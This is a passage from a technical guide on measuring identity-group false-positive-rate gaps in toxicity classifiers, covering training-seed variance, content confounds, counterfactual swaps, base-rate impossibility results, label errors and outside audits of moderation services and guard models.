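Everything so far concerns one trained classifier, but training the same model again on the same data gives a slightly different one, so Dixon and colleagues trained each of theirs ten times. Baldini and colleagues trained more than a dozen language models to detect toxic text. For each model, they compared texts that mentioned a topic such as religion with texts that did not, and measured the larger of the gaps in FPR and true-positive rate. When they changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, this measure could vary even more than accuracy did. Model size explained little of the variation in the gaps across models.

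In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times on census data to find the source of this variation. Changing only the order of the training examples produced nearly the full range of gaps between men and women, while changing only the starting weights had little effect. The most recent examples influence a model most, and its predictions for under-represented groups are the least stable. The gap also varied widely from one pass through the data to the next, long after accuracy had settled. They therefore suggest measuring the gap after each pass of a single run, which needs less computation than many runs. Their main evidence comes from small networks, so someone training a large language model should check this method against a few full runs.

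Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on the claim. Someone auditing the classifier a site uses today needs to test only that classifier, because its gap affects users regardless of what another seed would have produced. Someone claiming that a training method reduces bias needs several runs with and without the method, because a lucky seed may otherwise explain the improvement. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) adds that the seed can determine whether a moderation model removes a particular post, which is hard to justify to the person who wrote it.

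Training more models does not make up for having too few test texts. If ten models are all tested on the same 50 harmless sentences about a group, averaging their FPRs reduces the variation due to training but not the error from having only 50 sentences.

Language models that choose their words at random add another source of variation, since the same model may flag a comment once and pass it the next time. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for clustered and paired comparisons, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Miller advises getting several answers to each question and averaging them before computing the standard error. In his example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of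 questions.

Even numerical settings, such as the precision of the calculations, can change whether a gap passes a fairness audit. *Same Model, Different People* reran audits of fixed models under different settings and checked whether each gap stayed on the same side of a 0.05 limit. The verdict changed for 6 of the 17 gaps whose 95% interval included the limit, and for none of the other 43.

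## When a gap is not caused by the identity term

Suppose a classifier flags 11.5% of the harmless texts about one group and 3.9% of those about another, and the test is large enough to rule out chance. The first group's name may be causing the extra false positives, but a classifier that ignores both names could produce the same figures if the two sets of texts differ in other ways or if some of the labels are wrong. The tester needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. Adding harmless training examples that contain a word, as Dixon and colleagues did, won't help if the word isn't causing the false positives.

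### Unequal content

The two rates above come from an invented classifier that flags 2% of neutral sentences and 40% of sentences with reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse, whichever group they mention. Only the mix of sentences differs:

| | Reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% of sentences | 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9% |
| Group B | 25% of sentences | 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 40% = 11.5% |

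Differences in content between groups can also hide a bias. If a classifier raises the score of every text about a group, but people mostly write about that group in mild language, the group's false-positive rate may look normal.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song measured how much of the gap between groups comes from content. In September 2026, they had four language models from Chinese developers label HateCheck's 3,728 sentences as hateful or non-hateful and give a short reason for each label: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. Wang and Song then compared the groups again using only the 421 templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless) that HateCheck fills in identically for all seven groups.

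Their measure is the excess error, a group's error rate minus the average error rate of the other groups on the same templates. Let *e*(*t*, *g*) be 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g*, and 0 if it gets it right. With |*T*| templates and |*G*| groups:

Δ(*g*) = (1/|*T*|) Σₜ [ *e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/(|*G*| − 1)) Σ *e*(*t*, *h*) ]

The inner sum runs over every group *h* other than *g*. Here is how four harmless templates would count towards the excess FPR for black people:

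| Sentences the model flags | Contribution |
|---|---|
| All seven groups | 1 − 6/6 = 0 |
| Black people and one other group | 1 − 1/6 = +0.83 |
| One other group only | 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 |
| None | 0 |

The average excess is 17 percentage points (+0.17). A template that the model flags for every identity term adds nothing to this excess, however often the model makes that mistake.

Across all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM had a false-positive rate of 10.4% on those about black people and at most 3.6% on those about any other group. It made 13 false positives about black people, which implies about 125 harmless sentences. Eight of the 13 contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates shared across groups, the excess fell to 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 7.8.

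Wang and Song conclude that false-positive gaps largely vanish under this control, but that is too strong for GLM. The original gap was between 7 and 10 points, depending on the other groups' exact rates, so the control removed roughly half to two thirds of it. The interval for the remaining 3.6 points excludes zero, but only barely, and with 28 intervals across four models and seven groups, one or two would exclude zero by chance. The 3.6 points also amount to only three or four of the 96 sentences.

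The small number of harmless templates also makes findings of no gap less certain. DeepSeek's excess FPR for women was zero, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, but resampling the 96 templates can't produce a difference that none of them showed. A test with several hundred harmless templates might find one.

The false-negative gaps were more robust. On identical hateful templates, Hy4 missed statements about women 8.3 points more often than statements about other groups (5.4 to 11.2), DeepSeek 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) and GLM 1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1). Hy4 called "I have so much disdain for these women" personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its stated reasons showed a similar contrast on 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statements about some groups, including women, but not others. The stated reasons may not be what determined the labels,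 but the gaps are calculated from the labels alone.

Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close these gaps, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Comparing only false positives would not have revealed these gaps or the changes in them.

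Reclaimed slurs explain GLM's false positives, but the errors still do harm, because people who use such words about themselves lose their posts. Wang and Song acknowledge this harm and attribute it to policing how a group talks rather than to a reaction to the group's name. The excess error shows whether the name itself contributes to false positives. To estimate how many harmless posts about each group a site would remove, a tester needs to know the mix of posts on that site.

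### Matching the content of real texts

Real comments do not come in identical sets, but a tester can weight them so that their content matches. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method. The tester chooses a control variable, such as the type of content, and weights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the subgroup. The subgroup's error rate minus the weighted population's error rate is the part of the gap that the variable does not explain.

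Suppose that, across the whole population, a classifier flags 2% of neutral texts and 40% of texts that quote abuse. If 25% of a group's texts quote abuse and the rest are neutral, its expected FPR is 11.5%. If the group's measured FPR is also 11.5%, content explains the whole gap. If it is 15%, content leaves 3.5 percentage points unexplained.

Weighting by content type requires someone to label each text first, using types narrow enough to capture the differences that affect false-positive rates. It also requires comparable texts outside the group. If only comments about gay people contain reclaimed slurs, the other groups have no such comments to weight, and the tester can compare the groups only on the other types of content.

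A classifier can have a weighted gap of zero and still perform poorly. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the comparison can't separate errors caused by a badly fitted model from errors that even the best possible model would make. For example, a classifier that flags every quotation of abuse would have no gap, although better training might fix the fault. Pfohl and colleagues also show that the right control depends on why the groups differ. In their experiments on US census data, matching people on other characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in a model that predicted income than in one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

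### Swapping identity terms in real sentences

A more direct control is to change only the identity term in each comment. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of harmless comments about gay people and 4% of those about straight people. The tester replaces "gay" with "straight" in the first set, and the FPR falls to 5%. The term then accounts for seven of the eight percentage points in the gap, and the rest of the text for one. Replacing "straight" with "gay" in the second set may give a different split, because "gay" may affect the result more in some sentences than in others. Both swaps are therefore worth doing.

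Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied such swaps to a small neural network trained on Wikipedia comments. It scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98, "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. The researchers also took real comments of up to ten words from another forum and swapped the identity terms in each. Their measure, the counterfactual token fairness gap, is the average absolute change in score:

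gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all swapped versions *x*′ of comment *x*

The average was 0.14 for harmless comments. Like FPED, this average does not show which terms the classifier over-flags. A tester interested in false positives should count how many harmless comments cross the threshold in each direction.

The same study offers indirect evidence of how much of a gap remains when the identity term has no effect. Garg and colleagues trained a "blind" version of the network by replacing every term on a list with the same placeholder. The average difference in FPR between two identity terms fell from 8.4 points to 3.9. If these figures cover only the terms on that list, as the study's overall error rates do, the remaining 3.9 points must come from the rest of the comments, wrong labels or chance, because the network could not distinguish one term from another.

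Blindness is a poor remedy, however. The blind network scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, so it flagged both at a threshold of 0.5. A classifier can therefore get a perfect result on a swap test and still have a high FPR for every identity term.

Swapping one identity term for another can change whether a comment is toxic. "That's so gay" uses the identity term as an insult and "That's so straight" does not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals and expect them to be rarer among harmless comments, so they analysed those comments separately. They can still occur there, since changing "black power" to "white power" turns a civil-rights slogan into a racist one.

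Ignoring asymmetric swaps can make a classifier worse. A version of the network trained to give a comment and its swapped counterpart nearly the same score missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original network had caught. Of these, 27 were toxic partly because of the particular group they mentioned. The retrained version also corrected 20 of the original's mistakes, but none of those involved an asymmetric swap.

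Swaps can also produce unnatural sentences. To turn "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews, "church" must change to "synagogue" as well. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) automatically paired terms that appear in similar contexts, which produced "father–mother" but also "guy–wife" and "boy–person". A score that changes when "guy" becomes "wife" may reflect marriage or grammar as much as gender. A person should therefore read the swapped comments, discard the unnatural ones and confirm that both versions of the rest are harmless.

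### Base rates and the impossibility results

Groups also differ in how often the texts about them are harmful. In Civil Comments the base rate is 28.4% for comments that mention gay people and 8% overall. To see how this relates to the FPR, let *p* be the base rate. The share of all texts that are harmful and flagged is *p*(1 − FNR), and the share that are harmless and flagged is (1 − *p*) × FPR. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, so the second quantity divided by the first equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to study risk scores in criminal justice:

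FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a site wants 80% of its flags to be correct for both groups of comments, and wants to catch 80% of the harmful comments in both. The FPRs must then be:

Comments about gay people: 0.284/0.716 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 7.9%

All comments: 0.08/0.92 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 1.7%

If the site instead holds both FPRs at 1.7% and catches 80% of the harmful comments, 95% of its flags on comments about gay people will be correct, compared with 80% overall. While the base rates differ, the site can't equalise the FPR, the share of harmful comments caught and the share of flags that are correct, unless the classifier makes no false positives or catches nothing.

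This arithmetic explains a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white defendants did. With those base rates, equal PPVs and equal FNRs would make the FPR 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The FNR was also lower for black defendants, which widened the gap.

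Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within each group, for harmful texts to have the same average score in both groups, and for harmless texts to do so too. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. If harmful texts average *y* and harmless ones *x*, then:

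*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and so *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

Suppose two groups have different base rates of harmful comments, and a classifier's average score in each group equals that group's base rate. Harmful comments can then have the same average score in both groups, and harmless comments likewise, only if prediction is perfect, with every harmful comment scoring 1 and every harmless one scoring 0. Otherwise, at least one of these averages must differ between the groups. For example, if harmful comments average 0.54 in both groups, harmless ones must average 0.04 in a group with a base rate of 8% and 0.18 in a group with a base rate of 28.4%.

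Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. If small differences are acceptable, many models can come close to equal FPR, FNR and PPV at once, even when base rates differ moderately. In the example, FPRs of 3.5% and 1.5% with equal FNRs of 20% give PPVs of 90% and 82%. No measure differs by more than eight points, but harmless comments about gay people are still more than twice as likely to be flagged. When FPRs are this low, a tolerance set in percentage points should be small.

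*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the impossibility results to any finite list of fairness criteria. If two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy every criterion on the list and still violate another one. The paper also finds that approximate fairness is achievable, but that it reduces predictive accuracy more as the base rates move further apart.

None of these theorems implies that a higher base rate must raise the FPR. For example, base rates can differ when the harmless texts about both groups are alike, the harmful ones are alike too, and the classifier ignores the identity term. Pfohl and colleagues call this "label shift" and show that both error rates are then equal for the two groups; only the PPV differs.

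### Accurate scores and unequal error rates

An accurate classifier that uses the identity term as evidence can have a higher FPR on comments about one group because more of the comments about that group are toxic. For example, if a phrase is four times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones for every group, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a comment containing it is toxic by four. At a base rate of 8%, the odds rise from 0.087 to 0.35, a probability of 26%. At 28.4%, the base rate for comments about gay people, they rise from 0.40 to 1.59, a probability of 61%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags harmless comments containing the phrase when they are about gay people but not elsewhere, which raises the FPR for comments about gay people.

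Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that such a gap in false-positive rates is not a sign of unfairness. In their view, a fair system estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one threshold to everyone. If two groups have different distributions of risk, their error rates will usually differ, which they call the problem of infra-marginality. The threshold affects the people close to it, while a false-positive rate also depends on people far below it.

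If a classifier flags 40 of 1,000 harmless comments about a group, the false-positive rate (FPR) is 4%. If people then post another 1,000 plainly harmless comments about the group, such as film festival listings, and the classifier passes them all, the FPR falls to 2% even though the classifier still flags the same 40 comments.

Forcing the rates to be equal can also do harm. In COMPAS data on violent crime, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that equalising FPRs in the least harmful way would replace a shared risk threshold of 25% with thresholds of 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other, so people with the same estimated risk would be treated differently. Another way to equalise the rates would be to make the predictions for black defendants worse, until their AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

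Related work supports the objection. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) applied a common test for bias to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that differing risk distributions made the results misleading. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against equal FPRs as a measure of fairness, and notes that base rates of crime differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups.

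The objection is weaker for moderation than for courts. Nobody can know whether a defendant will reoffend, but a moderator can usually tell whether a comment is abusive by reading it. "I am a gay man" is harmless whatever share of other comments about gay people are toxic. The uncertainty in the Bayes calculation arises mostly because the classifier captures only part of the comment's meaning, and the calculation compensates by using how often other comments about the same group are toxic. Dixon and colleagues call this dependence on identity unintended bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves note that a perfect classifier has an FPR of zero for every group, whatever the base rates.

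An FPR gap also measures the extra burden on one group, even when the scores are accurate. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone rated high-risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the FPR gap times the difference between the long and short penalties. If a flag delays a comment by 24 hours, the 6.2-point gap in the earlier example means that harmless comments about gay people are delayed by an extra hour and a half on average.

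The choice of which measure to equalise therefore depends partly on values. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a child-welfare classifier whose team preferred equal error rates to calibration because equal error rates better matched what the team and its stakeholders wanted from a definition of fairness. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids part of the conflict between the two by requiring the scores to be calibrated and requiring equal error rates only for the final decisions.

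Templates largely avoid the dispute over base rates. They use the same sentences for every group and change only the identity term, so the base rates in the test are equal and the labels are clear. If a classifier flags "I am a gay person" but not "I am a tall person", a high base rate for "gay" in its training data may explain the flag but does not make it correct.

### Wrong toxicity labels

Toxic texts mislabelled as harmless inflate the measured FPR, as they would for the House tweets. If 2% of a group's "harmless" texts are toxic and the classifier flags 90% of those, they add about 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, to the group's measured FPR. If the other group's labels are correct, nearly all of those 1.8 points appear as a gap between the groups.

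A gap can appear even when labellers are equally careful with every group. Suppose they miss one toxic comment in ten, never call a harmless comment toxic, and the classifier's true FPR is 4% everywhere:

| | Comments about gay people | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 28.4% | 8% |
| Toxic comments labelled harmless, per 1,000 | 28 | 8 |
| All comments labelled harmless, per 1,000 | 744 | 928 |
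| Share of these that are toxic | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Measured FPR, if the classifier flags 90% of them | 7.3% | 4.7% |

Labellers miss the largest number of toxic comments about the group that people attack most often, so that group's measured false-positive rate rises most. The effect is smaller if the missed comments are subtle ones that the classifier misses too.

Labellers may wrongly mark harmless texts as toxic, which is a risk with tweets in African-American English. If the classifier flags the same texts, its false positives are counted as correct. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 harmless texts, and labellers wrongly mark 50 of those 100 as toxic. The measured false-positive rate is then 50/950, or 5.3%, instead of 10%.

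Annotators' opinions of a group can affect their labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups for warmth and competence, then to label 56 social media posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point on the eight-point competence scale, participants labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech, or about 23% more over the full scale. They also disagreed less when labelling posts about groups they considered competent. Perceived warmth made no significant difference.

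If annotators consider a group incompetent, they may label more of the hateful posts about it as harmless, and a classifier that correctly flags those posts will appear to make false positives. The study's evidence is a correlation, drawn from posts chosen because experts had disagreed about them, so the effect may be smaller on clearer posts. The study also found that a trained classifier's errors were associated with stereotypes embedded in language. If the same annotators label the training and test data, the classifier may learn their mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct.

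Wrong labels can also change a gap by shifting the threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used breast scans from three makes of machine. They changed the labels of 30% of patients in one tissue category from dense to not dense, but only for the make that supplied 89% of the images. They then set the threshold so that the overall FPR on a separate set of scans was 10%. When that set had the same wrong labels, correct detections of dense tissue were counted as false positives, so the threshold had to be higher. For that make, the model detected 89.8% of dense scans with a threshold based on correct labels, but 51.8% with one based on wrong labels. The difference between the highest and lowest true FPRs also shrank from 16 points to 7, although the model was the same. A tester who fixes a classifier's overall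 FPR at 5% should therefore check the labels used to set the threshold as carefully as those used to measure the gap.

Some apparent mistakes come from differing definitions of hate speech. All four of Wang and Song's models mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck sentences, whereas independent errors would have coincided on about three. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", so the models' definition of hate speech is evidently broader than HateCheck's. If one group's texts contain more personal abuse than another's, this difference in definition alone creates an FPR gap. A blind relabelling of the false positives, like the one proposed for the House tweets, will separate these cases from real mistakes.

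### Wrong identity labels

Finally, some texts may be in the wrong group. Random mistakes usually shrink a gap. If the true FPRs are 12% for a subgroup and 4% for the background, and a fifth of the texts labelled as the subgroup really belong to the background, the subgroup's measured FPR is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 4% = 10.4%.

Mistakes in identifying which comments are about a group can create a gap where none exists, if those mistakes are related to the classifier's decisions. Suppose 100 harmless comments are about gay people and 900 are not, and the classifier flags 10% of each. A search for "gay" and similar words finds all ten flagged comments about gay people, but only 60 of the 90 unflagged ones, because the other 30 use phrases such as "same-sex marriage". The measured FPR is 10/70, or 14.3%, while the rate for all other comments is 90/930, or 9.7%. The 14.3% is correct for comments that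 contain the search words, but it overstates the rate for comments about gay people.

In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) worked out the size of this error for medical data, where researchers often estimate patients' race from names and addresses. The error in the FPR depends on the average error in group membership among harmless cases that the system flagged and the average among those it did not. In the example, these averages are 0 and −30/900. When nobody knows the true groups, Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a plausible range for each average and reporting the lowest and highest FPR that result.

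With text, a tester can often estimate both quantities by reading separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged harmless comments. The samples need to come from the background as well as the subgroup, because comments that a word search misses end up in the background.

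## Testing moderation services and language models from outside

Many testers can only send text to a moderation service or language model and read the answer. This is enough to measure a false-positive rate (FPR), which requires only the classifier's decisions and correct labels. But these testers can't examine the training data to explain a gap in FPR between identity terms. They also may not know the threshold, what the service's categories mean, or whether the provider has replaced the model since the last test.

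### A protocol for outside tests

1. Record the date, the model's name and version, the threshold and every other setting, and save the full response to each text.
2. Decide which of the service's categories count as a flag before seeing any results.
3. Send the texts in random order, mixing the groups.
4. Send a fixed sample of about 200 texts twice at the start and again at the end.
5. Include harmless sentences with no identity term.

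If a service returns scores and leaves the threshold to the customer, the tester can try several thresholds. If it returns both scores and decisions, the tester can find the hidden threshold by sorting the texts by score. For example, if the highest-scoring unflagged text has 0.41 and the lowest-scoring flagged text has 0.43, the threshold lies between them. If the service returns only decisions, the tester can measure only one FPR per group, at the provider's threshold, and cannot compute an AUC.

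The choice of categories can change the result as much as the threshold does. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues list seven categories for Amazon's service and 16 for Google's, including "Finance" and "Politics". They looked for the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest score. This is reasonable, but each added category gives the service another chance to wrongly flag a text. If three categories each wrongly flag 3% of harmless texts, together they flag between 3% and 9%. A tester who picks categories by how well they match the labels should do so on a separate set of texts.

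Sending the sentences in random order protects the comparison between groups from changes to the model. If a tester sends the sentences about Muslims on Monday and those about Christians on Tuesday, an overnight update can look like bias. To check for updates, the tester runs the same sample twice at the start and again at the end. Differences between the first two runs reflect random variation, and a larger difference at the end suggests that the model has changed. If none of 200 randomly chosen texts gets a different decision, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such texts would.

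Providers change their models without notice. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a large collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, roughly halving the number of toxic prompts. Anyone who had tested one classifier before the update and another after it could have mistaken the change for a difference between the classifiers. OpenAI's moderation service poses the same problem, because the name "omni-moderation-latest" can refer to different models over time. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) mentions a project, AI Watchman, that tracks language models' refusals and detects unannounced changes in policy.

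Sentences without identity terms show how strict a service is in general. If it flags 35% of them and 38% of matching sentences with "deaf", most of its false positives have little to do with the word. Sentences without identity terms can also reveal undocumented limits. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an identity term after that point could not affect the result. A tester can check for such a limit by putting an obvious insult at the end of a long harmless text.

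Queries take time and money, and some services accept only one per second. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduced the number needed by choosing each batch of texts based on the results so far. Their method trains two stand-in models that reproduce those results, one with the largest possible gap between two groups and one with the smallest. It then sends the service the texts on which the stand-ins' results differ most. On a classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On a commercial language model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748.

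The method estimates differences in AUC within each group, which can miss a shift that raises all of a group's scores. A tester also can't calculate a false-positive rate by counting flags among the chosen texts, because they are not a random sample. A fixed set of templates is still the simpler way to measure false-positive rates.

### Commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* is the broadest of these audits. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services, using four English datasets in which half the texts were hateful. They ran the main tests in March and April, repeated them in June and July, and got consistent results. The table gives the overall FPRs. SBIC is a collection of posts in which much of the hate is implied.

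| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

The choice of dataset can affect the measured false-positive rate more than the choice of service. Perspective had the lowest rate of the five services on Civil Comments, but it flagged two in five harmless posts on HateXplain.

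For individual groups, the audit mostly reports pinned AUC, which mixes false positives with false negatives. The most striking false-positive rate for a group is Google's, which reached 99% on ToxiGen for texts about Jews and for texts about disabled people. Of 400 texts about Jews, 200 were hateful and 200 were harmless. Google flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

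The category mapping may explain part of this result. Google's categories include "Religion & belief" and "Health", which fit harmless sentences about Judaism and disability. If those categories counted as hate, Google would have had very high FPRs for both groups without treating either as toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's FPR stayed high in several configurations, so the mapping may not fully explain it.

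These figures come from different texts for each group. To compare groups on the same sentences, the researchers swapped identity terms in Dixon and colleagues' templates and in HateXplain posts, such as replacing "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". This produced 25,738 pairs of templated sentences and 9,190 pairs of posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service and both datasets. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" but 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

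Google showed no large difference between "Muslim" and "Christian", although its high FPRs had led the researchers to expect one. A category for religion would produce this pattern, since both words belong in it. The swaps produced no templated results for disability, because the templates do not contain the words the researchers used to represent that group, such as "disabled" and "handicapped".

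The swap results are differences in score, not in FPR, so they do not show how many harmless sentences crossed a threshold.

Two of the researchers read 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain to find out which kinds of sentence caused the errors. They also estimated how much each word contributed to a sentence's score by hiding words in the sentence. The table shows the main kinds of sentence as a share of each service's false positives.

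| Kind of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slur or swearing without hateful intent | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Hateful, according to the readers | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

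Neutral mentions, the problem that Dixon and colleagues described, were still the largest category of false positives for Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made up only 6% of Perspective's, perhaps because its developers had worked on the problem for years. The last row contains flags that the readers considered correct, so about an eighth of Perspective's measured false positives on these datasets may be labelling errors.

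A different measure can reverse the ranking of services. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested the OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai services on comments labelled for gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. They used demographic parity, which compares the share of each group's comments that a service flags, whether or not the comments are harmful. All four services had their largest gaps for sexual orientation, and OpenAI's was the largest of the four. Google, which had the highest FPRs in *Lost in Moderation*, was the fairest by this measure.

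One reason may be that Google flagged a larger share of comments than the others did, because a service that flags almost everything has almost no gap in demographic parity. The comments also differed between groups, so the study does not show that the identity terms caused the gaps. Achara and Chhabra used a threshold of 0.5 and found that raising it to 0.7 made some gaps smaller and others larger.

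### Open guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, usually to screen what people send to a chatbot and what it replies. An "unsafe" label can mean many things, but any tester can download an open guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, keep a copy, and repeat the test years later on the same version.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The table shows the share of sentences each model flagged.

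| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |

These figures are not FPRs, because nobody had labelled most of the sentences as harmful or harmless. The researchers had also kept only sentences that at least one of four older filters flagged. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, so the two groups' sentences clearly differed in content.

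The largest gap in the study has the same problem. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, but 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a word from the list of sexual words. Many of them may have been advertisements for pornography or sex work, which a guard model might flag whatever nationality they mentioned. Swapping the nationality in these sentences would show how much it contributed to the gap.

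Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. This suggests heavy over-flagging, but it doesn't measure the share of flags that would be wrong on a real site, because the researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the automated systems disagreed. They also asked the annotators whether to remove a document from training data, not whether it was hateful.

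A test of hate-speech detection should check the category of each verdict and count only those in the hate category. In the study, among sentences that none of the older filters had flagged, 34.7% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property and 33.9% concerned privacy.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it to attack people. No system reliably agreed with their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed by black communities. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better than general language models.

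The posts differ between slurs, so the result may partly reflect how hard each set was to classify. The annotators also answered as if the writer belonged to the group, which a classifier cannot determine from the text alone. And the researchers counted any "unsafe" label from Llama Guard as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, even though the model may have flagged something else in the post. The study is therefore better evidence that these systems handle reclaimed slurs badly than of how much worse they treat one group than another.

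### Language models as classifiers

When a site uses a general language model as a moderator, the prompt is part of the classifier. A tester should use the site's own prompt if possible, and publish the full prompt either way. Small details can matter. Chance and Chang cite research in which changing capitalisation and punctuation affected a model's performance.

The definition of hate speech in the prompt also matters, but the model may not follow it. Chance and Chang compared a basic prompt with one that explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory slurs. The explanation changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, adding a definition barely changed one gap and appeared to widen another. A tester who doesn't have a site's prompt to copy should run the same sentences with at least two prompts, one with the test set's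 definition and one without, and report each group's FPR for both. Choosing the prompt that gives the smallest gap would bias the result.

Some models refuse to answer. Suppose a model flags 8 of 100 harmless sentences about a group, passes 82 and refuses to classify 10:

| Treatment of refusals | FPR |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 8/100 = 8% |
| Leave them out | 8/90 = 8.9% |
| Count them as flags | 18/100 = 18% |

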